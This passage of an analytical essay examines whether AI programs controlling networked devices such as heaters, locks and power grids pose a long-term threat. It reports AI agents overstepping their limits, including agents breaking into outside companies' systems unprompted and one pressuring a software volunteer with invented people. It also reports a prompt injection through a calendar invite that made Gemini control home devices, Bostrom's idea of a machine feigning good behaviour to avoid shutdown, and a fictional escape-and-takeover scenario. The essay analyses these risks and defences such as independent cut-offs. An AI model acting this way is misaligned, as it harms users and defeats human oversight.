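Attackers have used computers to cause blackouts, but not by switching on networked heaters. On 23 December 2015, intruders entered the control systems of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and disconnected 30 substations for three hours, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. A second attack, on 17 December 2016, left part of Kyiv without electricity for over an hour.

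The 2015 attack needed control of 30 substations, each supplying about 7,500 customers on average. In the British model, it would take 342,000 heaters to make the grid cut off anyone. This difference doesn't show up in a count of connected devices. The equipment that matters most for premise 4 is a small number of switches, pumps and valves that each serve thousands of people.

People planned and carried out the Ukrainian attacks. Such attacks are a separate worry from machines acting in ways nobody foresaw, even when the attackers use AI. In 2025, for example, the security researchers Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair hid instructions in a calendar invitation. When Google's AI assistant, Gemini, read the calendar for its user, it followed the instructions. The researchers could make it turn off lights, open shutters and switch on a boiler in a home.

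The demonstration is good evidence that a language model can turn text into a physical effect its user never requested. It is not evidence that the model would have thought of opening the shutters by itself, because the researchers chose that action. In the terms used for reported surprises, the assistant made an error by treating a stranger's text as an instruction from its user. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, by contrast, acted unprompted, but only on computers.

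If an agent controlled a heating system and could act unprompted, the harm it could do would still depend on the equipment. Turning off the lights in one flat is a nuisance, but sending the same command to every boiler a company manages could affect a grid.

### Many brands and few servers

One objection to premise 4 is that real devices are too varied and unreliable to act as one machine. They come from many manufacturers, run different software, lose their connections and respond late. These differences and faults reduce the danger. If a fifth of the 100,000 heaters fail to respond, the jump in demand falls to 240 megawatts. Soltan and colleagues concede that air conditioners take 10 to 15 seconds to reach full power, which makes a sudden jump hard to produce. They also concede that only devices on the same grid add to the jump.

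Spreading a jump in demand over even a few seconds reduces its effect on the grid. Maksud and Lakshminarayana compared a jump of 881 megawatts in a single step with the same increase in three steps over five seconds. With batteries available, only the single step took the frequency out of its normal range. For a jump of 1,541 megawatts, the steps delayed the automatic disconnection of customers from 28 seconds to 85.

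But variety in the devices gives little protection if the same servers control them. In 2016 Schneier expected much of the internet of things' computing to take place on remote servers. Soltan and colleagues note that a single home assistant can operate appliances from many makers. Suppose ten manufacturers have each sold 100,000 water heaters in Britain. A faulty program at one manufacturer controls 300 megawatts, well below the limits in the British model. If four manufacturers let the same energy-saving service schedule their heaters, a faulty program there controls 1,200 megawatts. That is enough to make the model grid cut off customers if it has no batteries.

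The variety of networked devices has not always prevented mass security failures. The Mirai botnet, a network of hijacked devices, contained about 600,000 cameras, video recorders and routers, many of which had easily guessed default passwords. Its operators used them to flood other computers with traffic.

Most household devices, including the billions of lamps, speakers and televisions, control very little, but a smart thermostat, which uses almost no electricity itself, can switch an air conditioner on and off. Soltan and colleagues estimated that smart thermostats in North America controlled about 35 gigawatts in 2018, assuming each switched two 1-kilowatt air conditioners. That was about 7 percent of peak winter demand in the United States. No single company or program controlled all of it, so the figure is an upper bound on what those thermostats could do together.

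The strongest objection is that much dangerous equipment has no connection to the internet, and staff can often operate it by hand if the controls fail. A program cannot send a command to a valve that has only a handwheel. This may be the main reason premise 4 does not apply to many waterworks and factories. Manual operation also limits how long the harm lasts.

A program might still operate such a valve through a person. The heating program in the forty buildings could send a plumber an ordinary work order to close it, and the plumber would have no reason to doubt the instruction. Human attackers have long worked through other people. Before the 2015 blackout in Ukraine, attackers got into the electricity companies' systems by sending deceptive emails to staff. The agent in AISI's tests that put pressure on a software volunteer was also trying to work through a person.

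A plumber can refuse, as that volunteer did, or can telephone the office or notice the old man at the door. Working through people is also slow. The program can lock forty entrances within a second, but closing forty valves by hand would take forty plumbers most of a day.

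## Whether outcomes can be limited without predicting actions

People can prevent harm without predicting the action that would cause it. For example, a plumber whom a program orders to close a valve can refuse when he finds an old man at the door, even if he did not expect the order. Premise 5, that designers cannot rule out harm from unforeseen actions in advance, would follow almost directly from premise 1 if people could prevent only what they can predict. Two mathematical arguments seem to support premise 5, one about predicting an agent smarter than oneself and one about checking programs for harm.

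### What Yampolskiy's proof assumes

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) offers a proof that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its goals.

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, which is a system smarter than any person.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
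3. Someone who makes the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. No person is that smart, so the supposition is false.

This presents Vinge's Principle as a proof. The proof holds only if the predictor is a person without tools, the prediction is exact, and it arrives in time to act on.

Step 4 is only about people, so it does not rule out that an engineer and a computer together might match the superintelligence. An equally smart copy of the program is an even clearer case. Approximate predictions are a problem for step 2. An engineer may correctly predict every night that the water in a boiler will stay between 40 and 80 degrees, yet be unable to choose a single heating command as well as the program does.

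Yampolskiy accepts much of this. He says that statistical predictions can do better than chance, and he quotes Michael Nielsen's suggestion that people can at least exclude what the laws of physics forbid. The subtitle of the journal version of *Unpredictability of AI* also limits the claim to predicting "All Actions" of a smarter agent. But Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible. His proof does not show that, because it is about predicting actions and safety depends on outcomes.

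In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that designers don't need to predict every output, only whether the results will fall within an acceptable set. They suspect that even this is impossible for a very intelligent agent. In their view, no agent can be certain of the result of its own deliberation before it has deliberated. If designers had a simple procedure for predicting whether the agent's choices would be safe, the agent could apply it to itself and learn the result before deliberating, so no such procedure can exist.

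Even if that is right, it matters only where safety depends on what the agent decides. If the lock is strong enough, a prisoner who has not decided whether to try to escape can still be sure of waking up in his cell tomorrow. He does not have to predict his decision, because he knows it will make no difference.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also explain why designers can't simply rely on the agent's goal. Suppose they train a robot to find a red square in a maze. It may instead have learned to seek red floors, and start painting the ground once somebody gives it red paint. A good lock would still work whichever goal the robot had learned.

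### No checker for every program

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. The theorem applies to what a program does, not to features of its text such as its length, which can be checked.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) gives an informal version of the reasoning. Suppose a checker could read the code of any program and always determine correctly whether the program is safe. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, does something unsafe if the result is "safe", and behaves safely if the result is "unsafe". The checker would be wrong either way, so no such checker can exist.

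*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this kind of result to harm. It starts from the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever finish. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no general procedure can solve it. The paper then describes a program that runs another program and, if that one finishes, harms people. A procedure that could always tell whether the combined program was harmful could also solve the halting problem, so no such procedure can exist.

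For example, a heating program might search for an odd perfect number and open a steam valve when it finds one. A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 equals 1 + 2 + 3. Mathematicians have never found an odd one. The program would be only a few lines long, but reading them would not reveal whether the valve would ever open.

Alfonseca and colleagues next assume that a superintelligence could run any program on any input. They conclude that no algorithm can always decide whether the superintelligence will harm people, and that perfect containment is therefore impossible.

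*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), published by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, points out that Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, but not a proof about a particular program. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that people make reliable calculators even though no general procedure can decide whether a program will always behave like a calculator.

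Alfonseca and colleagues used busy beavers to show how hard the problem is, but a later result about them illustrates the reply. A busy beaver is the program that writes the most symbols before it stops, among all programs of a given size. No general procedure can identify busy beavers. In the preprint of their paper, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) reported that the record holder with five internal states stopped after 47,176,870 steps. About 40 other machines seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration settled all the remaining cases with a computer-checked proof and confirmed the record holder, so the problem is now solved for every machine of that size, although it is still undecidable in general.

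Alfonseca and colleagues accept that engineers can verify restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but argue that nobody could restrict a superintelligence that much, because it would have powerful sensors and take on problems such as epidemics. This argument is somewhat persuasive. Nobody knows how to prove that a large language model will never choose to do harm, and Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that such models can in principle simulate any program. But Alfonseca and colleagues also concede that approximate methods might make the error rate arbitrarily small, though never zero, and most engineering has to accept some risk of error.

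*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) makes the strongest recent claim of this kind, that no algorithm can determine in general whether a system that is safe today will still be safe after it modifies itself. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that people can verify one fixed system at one moment, although the check may take impossibly long. For example, a controller that reads 100 sensors, with 10 bits from each, has 2^1000 possible inputs, a 302-digit number. If Gumbau Mezquita is right, a safety certificate for the forty buildings' program could become worthless the next time the program updates itself.

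Melo and colleagues describe getting around much of this by leaving the clever program unverified and putting a simple filter on its output. Their example is a network that estimates how likely it is that a picture shows a cat. The network might produce any number, so the last step changes everything below 0 to 0 and everything above 1 to 1. The final number is then certain to lie between 0 and 1, even if nobody understands the network. The network must also answer in finite time, so the designers add a timer that supplies a default answer if it does not.

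The same filter could block any command from a heating program to heat water above 80 degrees. But the filter limits only the command, so the water can still overheat if a switch sticks. To limit the temperature itself, the company needs something that acts on the boiler.

### A cut-off that ignores the controller

Suppose one of the forty buildings has an electric boiler with a 1,000-litre tank and a 100-kilowatt heating element. Every five minutes the learning program chooses a water temperature between 40 and 90 degrees, in steps of a tenth of a degree. It therefore has 501 choices, 288 times a day. The number of possible daily schedules has 778 digits, and the engineers cannot predict which one the program will produce.

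They do need the water to stay below 90 degrees, so that it never comes close to boiling. An electrician therefore fits a cut-off, a separate switch with its own temperature sensor. It disconnects the element when the sensor reads 85 degrees and reconnects it after the water has cooled. The water can rise slightly further, because the sensor may be inaccurate, the switch takes time to react, and the element is still hot when the current stops. The highest temperature the water can reach is

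*T* + *e* + (*H* × *t* + *R*) / (*m* × *c*),

where

- *T* is the cut-off temperature, 85 degrees
- *e* is the sensor's largest error, 2 degrees
- *H* is the element's full power, 100 kilowatts
- *t* is the longest delay before the switch opens, 30 seconds
- *R* is the heat left in the element, 1,200 kilojoules
- *m* is the mass of the water, 1,000 kilograms
- *c* is the energy that warms a kilogram of water by one degree, 4.2 kilojoules.

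The last part comes to (3,000 + 1,200) / 4,200, or 1 degree, so the water never gets hotter than 88 degrees.

The formula does not contain the program's commands. In the notation used earlier, if *s* is water at 90 degrees, P(*s* | *a*) is zero for every action *a* the program can take, so P(*s*) is zero whatever the values of P(*a*). The engineers do not need to know what the program will do. The limit holds whether the program is highly capable, it has misread a thermometer, or a criminal has taken control of it.

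An independent safety limit is a device or rule outside the controller that keeps a physical quantity within a range whatever the controller commands. *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025) proposes building AI safety on such limits, which would restrict a machine's speed, force and reach. They are modeled on the circuit breaker, which responds to current and which software cannot override. The paper outlines a research plan and does not report tests, but engineers have relied on circuit breakers for over a century.

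A limit can rule out useful actions. When electricity is cheap, the program might save money by storing water at 89 degrees, but the cut-off prevents that. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) proves an extreme version of this trade-off. It defines a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, and shows that if people rely on such a system, there will be some problems that a person can easily solve and the system cannot. The definitions are very strict, and the result may not hold under looser ones.

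### How the guarantee can fail

The proof is only as reliable as its description of the boiler. The table shows what happens to the limit when the real boiler differs from the one in the formula.

| Difference | Highest water temperature |
|---|---|
| None | 88°C |
| Scale on the sensor makes the cut-off take 5 minutes to react | 94°C |
| Hot water collects at the top of the tank, so the element heats only 100 kg | 97°C |
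| Solar panels on the roof also heat the tank | The cut-off sets no limit |

The arithmetic is correct in every row, so checking it again would not reveal the problem. Somebody has to inspect the boiler, because engineers can easily leave out a physical influence, as the evolved radio showed.

The cut-off must also be independent of the program. Suppose the program overheats the water on one day in 1,000, and the cut-off fails on one day in 1,000. If the failures are unrelated, they coincide on one day in a million. But if both use the same thermometer, and a faulty thermometer causes most of the failures, the water will overheat on roughly one day in 1,000, so the cut-off adds almost no protection. A cut-off would also add almost none if it were only a setting in software that the program could change.

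A program can also wear out a separate cut-off switch that it doesn't control, by triggering it too often. Suppose the program learns that it can store the most cheap heat by requesting 90 degrees every night and leaving the cut-off to stop the heating. A switch meant for emergencies then has to work 365 times a year. If it fails once in 1,000 uses, the chance of at least one failure within a year is about 31 percent (1 − 0.999^365). If the program overheated the water only once in ten years, the chance would be about 0.01 percent. The limit therefore depends on the program's behaviour, through the number of times the switch is needed. A cut-off that had to be reset by hand would reveal the pattern on the first morning, because the heating would stay off until somebody reset it.

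Even a perfect cut-off protects only against the harm its designers had in mind. The program could lower the bill by keeping the water at 40 degrees, a temperature at which the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease multiply. An upper limit would not prevent this, so the company would need a lower limit too. Other harms are difficult to measure. No sensor can detect whether a tenant is in distress, but a door handle that always works by hand would protect the old man in the snow without one.

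Young argues that this problem is permanent. If *O* stands for what is truly harmful and *I* for the written rules, he states that the information they share is always less than the information in the concept itself:

*I*(*O*; *I*) < *H*(*O*),

where *H*(*O*) measures how uncertain we are about what counts as harm before we consult the rules. The general theorem he cites shows only that the left side cannot be larger than the right. It is strictly smaller if the rules leave some cases unclear, and that is very close to what Young wants to prove. His conclusion is nonetheless plausible for a word like "harm". It doesn't apply to "water above 90 degrees", which leaves little to interpret.

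Rules about an agent's actions are harder to get right than limits on a physical quantity. *AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how fixed safety rules become outdated as developers update the agent and give it new tools. Permitted actions can also be dangerous in combination. For example, an agent that is allowed to read a password and to contact an outside service may be leaking the password if it does one after the other. The paper's program revises expert rules using runs that people have labelled safe or unsafe. On tasks for household robots and similar agents, the revised rules reached an F1 score of 0.93 out of 1, a measure that combines the share of alarms that were justified with the share of unsafe runs that the rules caught. That is accurate enough for a useful alarm, but not for a safety device such as a boiler cut-off.

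### Six boilers and one transformer

A limit on each device does not necessarily limit what the devices do together. Suppose six of the buildings stand on one street and share a transformer that can carry 500 kilowatts. At two in the morning, when electricity becomes cheap, the program turns on all six boilers, which together draw 600 kilowatts. No tank exceeds 88 degrees and every cut-off works as intended, but the transformer is overloaded.

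This is synchronised demand on the scale of a street, and the company can prevent it by limiting the boilers' total power. If hardware in each building allows its boiler at most 83 kilowatts, the six together can never draw more than 498 kilowatts. But a boiler then cannot use its full power even when the other five are off. The company also has to know which buildings share a transformer and what the neighbours' equipment might draw from it.

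A fuse at the transformer avoids these difficulties because it responds to the total current, whatever causes it. But if it blows, it leaves six buildings without power on a winter night. Engineers choose what a safety device should do when it is triggered, and switching everything off is not always safe. A boiler can be off for an hour or two without harming anyone, but cutting the power to a street can trap people in lifts.

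### Proofs for more capable systems

Several researchers want to extend this kind of guarantee from boilers to advanced AI. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that mathematical proof is the only way to be sure of controlling a machine smarter than people. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but a simple, cheap device can check one. No machine can construct a valid proof of a false statement, however intelligent it is. People could therefore let an untrusted AI write both a program and a proof that the program meets their requirements, and run the program only if the proof passes the check.

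Tegmark and Omohundro would build the check into physical equipment. A drone would not take off, and a machine that makes DNA would not run, without a proof that the action complied with the rules. They expect people to keep control of writing the requirements. AI would discover useful methods and then rewrite them as ordinary code, because the workings of neural networks seem too messy to verify. People have built whole operating systems with proofs of their properties, but this took enormous effort, and the plan relies on AI to do such work much faster.

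A larger group that included Tegmark and Omohundro, along with Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, set out a more general scheme. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that a system should come with

- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings
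- a verifier, which produces evidence, such as a proof, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

In the boiler example, the specification is that the water stays below 90 degrees, the world model is the description of the tank, and the arithmetic is the verifier. The guarantee can be absolute, or it can be an upper limit on the probability of harm.

Dalrymple and colleagues think that testing alone cannot provide enough confidence. They suggest that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without trouble, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. That estimate is generous, because a car that averages one failure per million miles has about a 37 percent chance of finishing the test without any. The result may also stop applying if other drivers become more aggressive around such cars. Engineers faced a similar problem with bridges. About a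 quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later reduced the rate to less than 0.4 percent.

The main objection is that this approach only moves the difficulty to the world model. A speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that somebody must still show that the model matches the real world closely enough. The speaker would rather spend the time studying specific dangers directly. Other critics add that physics, chemistry and biology lack anything close to a complete set of formal rules. In a comment on LessWrong's *limitations on formal verification for ai safety*, a defender of the approach replies that physicists do have a complete formal account of the fundamental laws that govern everyday life, and that engineers can design systems so that people can verify them.

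The argument from fundamental laws is weak. Nobody can calculate the behaviour of a building from its particles, and chaos would make the calculation fail even with a large enough computer. The argument from design is much better, because a safety proof can use an inexact model as long as it errs in the safe direction. The boiler formula ignores the heat that escapes through the walls of the tank, so its prediction is too high and therefore safe. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for pessimistic models like this wherever they are feasible. They work well for temperature, pressure and speed. It is much harder to find a pessimistic but still useful model of how a tenant will react to a message, and the critics have the better case there.

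Work since 2025 has not removed this difficulty. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety as a priority, but says that formal world models are still hard to build and that a guarantee can cover only some parts of a system, as the boiler's does. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) is more hopeful. It cites research in which programs learned simplified models of their surroundings whose error was measurable, and proposes that agents keep improving such models as they work.

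A model with a small average error can still be unsafe. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, reviewed 163 works and concluded that accurate predictions do not by themselves make a system safe, because errors can also arise in what the system observes or remembers and in how it carries out a plan. *Reduced-Order Models* (2026) sets a stricter standard for equipment that must not fail. For every action it proposes, a model must either predict the result within a certified margin or report that it cannot. KataGo would fail this test because it put its chance of winning above 99 percent in games it was about to lose.

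Writing the specification is the other difficulty. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes systems that translate ordinary instructions for a robot into formal logic, which software can compare with the robot's plan. In one study it cites, OpenAI's GPT-5 usually wrote formal models with correct grammar, but it was unclear whether the models captured the intended meaning. If a rule is badly translated, a verifier will still approve any plan that satisfies it. For a boiler, the rule is a single number that an engineer can check.

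### Guidance and law

In December 2025 CISA and its partner agencies published voluntary guidance on AI in operational technology. It advises operators to keep people responsible for decisions that affect safety, and to include failsafe mechanisms so that a plant can keep running without the AI if necessary. It also says that language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions for such equipment. This advice is close to the boiler arrangement, in which the program may pursue savings but does not control the cut-off.

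Some binding rules go further, although most were not written with AI in mind. The European Union's Pressure Equipment Directive, which covers steam boilers, requires safety devices to be independent of other functions unless those functions cannot affect them. Under the EU's Lifts Directive, the device that stops a falling lift must be independent of whatever the lift hangs from. Both directives apply whatever the type of controller, including a neural network. The EU's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, does address machines whose behaviour evolves as they learn. It requires that their control systems never take them beyond their defined task and movement space.

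These laws deal with one boiler, lift or machine at a time. A British rule for car chargers comes closer to dealing with many devices acting together. By default, new chargers for homes and workplaces must wait for a random time of up to ten minutes before they start. With this delay, the 50 chargers in one of the forty buildings would add about 35 kilowatts a minute instead of 350 at once. The national grid can handle this gradual rise much more easily, but after ten minutes all 50 chargers are running and the local transformer still has to carry the full 350 kilowatts.

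## Whether to treat this as a serious long-term threat

Safeguards such as cut-offs, door handles and random delays cost money, and so do research and regulation. Even someone who accepts the five premises only in part still has to decide whether to spend that money on the risk from capable programs and networked devices rather than on other problems. Anyone who calls the threat serious is claiming that the harm is possible, that it is probable enough to matter, and that work on it now is worth the cost.

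People can accept one of these claims and reject another. A program that controls the locks could shut an old man out in the snow, so harm is possible. An asteroid could hit one of the forty buildings, but the company does not reinforce the roofs against it because that is so unlikely. Most writers who dismiss the worry think the harm is very improbable, or that people will have plenty of time to deal with it later.

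### Machines that are too dumb

In *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (2017), Alan Bundy, a computer scientist at the University of Edinburgh, argued that the danger comes from machines that are too dumb for the tasks people give them, rather than from smart ones. His examples of successful AI were Deep Blue, AlphaGo, IBM's quiz champion Watson and Boss, a self-driving car that won an American competition in 2007. Each was excellent at one task but useless at everything else, and Deep Blue and AlphaGo even needed a person to move the pieces.

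People who see such a success tend to assume the machine is clever in other ways too. They then rely on it for tasks outside its competence, as when a diagnostic program recommends the wrong treatment for a disease it does not cover. Such a mistake can kill a patient, but Bundy does not consider it a threat to humanity.

Myriam Abramson, a reader of Bundy's article, wrote in a published exchange with him that she could imagine general intelligence spreading through communication networks and tens of millions of connected devices. Bundy replied that she was making the mistake he had described, by extrapolating from narrow successes to general ones.

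The premise that AI systems are narrow is out of date now that general-purpose models exist. The same language model can write software, explain why an office needs fresh air and program a robot dog it has never controlled before. Bundy did not call general intelligence impossible, but he thought it was distant, partly because common-sense reasoning had proved so hard. On this point, later developments support Abramson's letter more than Bundy's reply.

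Bundy's other premises have held up well. People still trust machines outside their competence, and machines often fail to detect when they are outside it, as when KataGo predicted wins in games it was about to lose. Bundy wanted designers to make systems detect their limits and warn their users, though he pointed out that such systems are hard to verify. But he was wrong to treat "too dumb" and "too smart" as alternatives, since the model that published a malicious package on the real internet had the skill to do it and still mistook the internet for a simulation.

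Bundy also made an exception to his claim that dumb machines threaten only individuals. In 1983 the American government proposed a defence system in which satellites would detect Soviet missiles and lasers would destroy them within seconds, too quickly for a person to approve the decision. Bundy and other computer scientists argued that the system would probably react to a false alarm and start the war it was meant to prevent. Earlier warning systems had mistaken a moonrise and a flock of geese for an attack, but people had been there to stop any retaliation. So even on Bundy's account, a dumb machine can threaten many people at once, depending on what it controls and how fast it acts.

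### Squirrels and old factories

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. A squirrel can remember for years where it buried several thousand acorns, and a calculator is better at arithmetic than anyone, but neither is smarter than a person. Kelly also expected machines to face the same trade-offs as all engineering, so that specialists would outperform a mind built for everything.

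*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, found these arguments unconvincing. One reason to agree is that a machine that is better than a person at every skill a job requires is better at that job, whether or not intelligence can be measured on a single scale. The worry about networked devices doesn't depend on such broad ability, because a heating program that is useless outside its field can still choose valve settings that no engineer would have predicted.

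Kelly's other argument, against what he called "thinkism", is more relevant to physical equipment. Thinkism is the belief that enough intelligence can solve any problem by thought alone. Physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would still have to build a particle collider to discover anything new about particles. The cooling trials at two commercial sites support his argument, because the program could learn no faster than the plants produced measurements. This makes a sudden leap in physical skill less likely, but a machine could still become highly skilled over several years.

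The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, warned against exaggerated expectations in *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (MIT Technology Review, 2017). He wrote that a program able to label a photograph "people playing Frisbee in a park" had no chance of answering whether a person can eat a Frisbee, but current models answer such questions easily.

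Brooks's observations about equipment have held up better. Factories mostly run on programmable logic controllers, a type of industrial computer introduced in 1968, and engineers often connect them with individual cables instead of an open network. Changing how a factory works can take weeks of study and rewiring. One major manufacturer of the controllers told Brooks it aimed for three software upgrades every 20 years. He concluded that very intelligent machines would not arrive suddenly, because people would first gain long experience with less capable ones.

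In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026), Brooks still holds that software typically takes 20 years or more to spread widely and that hardware takes longer. In 1987 he saw his first presentation about a self-driving car on a motorway. By 2026 the American market leader, Waymo, had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a tiny fraction of the city's cars. When a reader suggested that adoption cycles were getting shorter, Brooks answered that people had made the same mistake about every earlier technology.

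Slow replacement of hardware protects the factory whose controllers have no connection to an outside network. It protects the forty buildings much less, because the program that controls their valves runs on a server, where its supplier can replace it overnight without changing the valves. Slow replacement can also make the problem worse. If the company fits locks this year that nobody can open by hand, they may still be on the doors in 20 years, when a far more capable program may control them.

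### A normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give the fullest argument that adoption will be slow. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform society over decades, with people remaining in control. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing itself. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice, but that took more than two decades because every stage had to be safe enough for the road.

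One of their examples shows why caution is justified. A program for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. It had partly learned to detect infections that doctors already suspected, because one of the facts it used was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics.

Narayanan and Kapoor think cautious adoption will also expose machines that take their instructions too literally. A robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible might steal them. Its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone let it make important decisions.

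Trials can reveal a fault that appears often, but a rare one may not show up even in many trials. If a heating program failed as rarely as Anthropic's agents broke into real systems, about once in 23,500 runs, it would have about a 96 percent chance of getting through 1,000 trial nights without failing. Across the forty buildings, it would still have about a 46 percent chance of failing at least once in its first year.

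The argument also covers only the devices that people choose to hand over to machines. In a 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute), Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt a technology. The same is true of an agent that breaks into other people's systems, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

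The 2025 essay briefly considers a very similar threat, in which a misbehaving agent controls almost every consumer device. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it might cause catastrophic loss of data, but they regard such concentration of control as a bigger problem than the accident itself, and they propose spreading control among many organisations. The calculations about water heaters support their view.

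Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) later explained, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that threats to humanity's existence were a valid worry, though he expected AI's effects to take decades because there are so many bottlenecks.

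Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, adds that the framework holds unless the trend breaks, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design even better ones. After the summer's incidents, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, offered what they called a middle ground between people who work on cybersecurity and people who work on AI safety.

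*AI is not normal technology*, a critical essay on LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. This is a fair logical point, since change that begins slowly can speed up later, but it does not show that it will.

### Starting before anyone is sure

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has given the best-known reason not to wait. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he argued that people cannot deal with threats to humanity's survival by trial and error, because nobody would be left to learn from the error. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he added that early trials might not expose a dangerous machine. If the machine understood its situation, it might behave well while it was weak, to avoid being switched off, and misbehave once it was strong.

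Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem. They argue that developers can look inside a system, test it throughout its use and get help from other AI systems, and that many defences would work whatever the system's goals. They are more confident than the evidence justifies. Anthropic's agents had been in outside companies' systems for months before anyone noticed, although the agents had not hidden a long-term plan.

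Bostrom's argument applies to few of the accidents described so far. If the program lets a pipe freeze, the company repairs the pipe and adds a rule about frost. Even after a national blackout, people could still investigate what went wrong. Each of these accidents may be irreversible for its victims, but society can learn from it. Trial and error fails only if the harm is so large that society cannot recover, and the research on power grids gives no reason to expect household devices alone to cause such harm.

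Stuart Russell's argument in *Human Compatible* (2019) is more useful here because it also applies to threats that would not end humanity. He wrote that when to start work on a problem depends on both when it will arrive and how long the solution will take. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to begin work. His 2014 essay *Of myths and moonshine* warns against relying on experts who put a danger centuries away. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms, and less than 24 hours later Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

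That story shows that experts can be badly wrong about timing, but people remember it because it is unusual. Many predicted breakthroughs never came. Russell's point about lead time is stronger, and Brooks's account of old equipment supports it. If buildings keep their locks for 20 years, a company that wants all its locks to open by hand in 2046 must start choosing such locks now or pay to replace others early.

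### Not knowing the winning move

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that if anyone uses anything like present methods to build an AI that is better than people at almost every mental task, everyone on Earth will die.

Sceptics often ask how exactly a computer program would kill anybody. Yudkowsky and Soares reply with an example of Vingean uncertainty, in which an amateur playing Stockfish cannot say which move will beat him but should still expect to lose. They add that an Aztec warrior who saw the first Spanish ships was in danger from guns even though he could not have imagined them.

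Yudkowsky and Soares describe how software might gain the ability to act in the physical world. A program with internet access could steal or earn money, then pay people to act for it or deceive them into doing so. It could take over robots and order biological material from laboratories. In time it could build its own equipment and no longer need people. Their book illustrates this with a fictional AI named Sable, which escapes from its developer and eventually arranges the release of an engineered virus. They offer the story as one possibility because, by their own argument, they could not predict the real course of events.

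Agents have already taken small versions of some early steps, such as spending a stranger's test currency and inventing people to pressure a software volunteer. No system has taken the many steps between those cases and a program with its own factories.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the comparison with chess because it rewards fast calculation, which they think matters little in most real work, and so exaggerates the machine's advantage. When a task does need superhuman speed, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast parts with narrow tools and keep control of the whole. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think an experiment in which people give a small bonus to charity would not be a good test of persuasion, because people often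 give to charity anyway.

Clara Collier, reviewing the book in *Asterisk* (2025), objects instead that its argument relies on a sudden jump in capability without adequately showing that one will happen. A program that escaped onto the internet would also start without factories, laboratories or power stations, so its position would be closer to Stockfish's in the handicap games than in an ordinary game.

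Yudkowsky and Soares are right that failing to imagine a harmful action is no evidence of safety. But the amateur expects to lose because he knows that Stockfish is stronger and is playing against him. The program in the forty buildings is stronger only at heating, and it is not working against the tenants. Their conclusion holds only for a machine that is better than people at acting in the world generally and has aims that conflict with people's survival. Most of the dispute is about how likely anyone is to build such a machine.

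### What experts say about the odds

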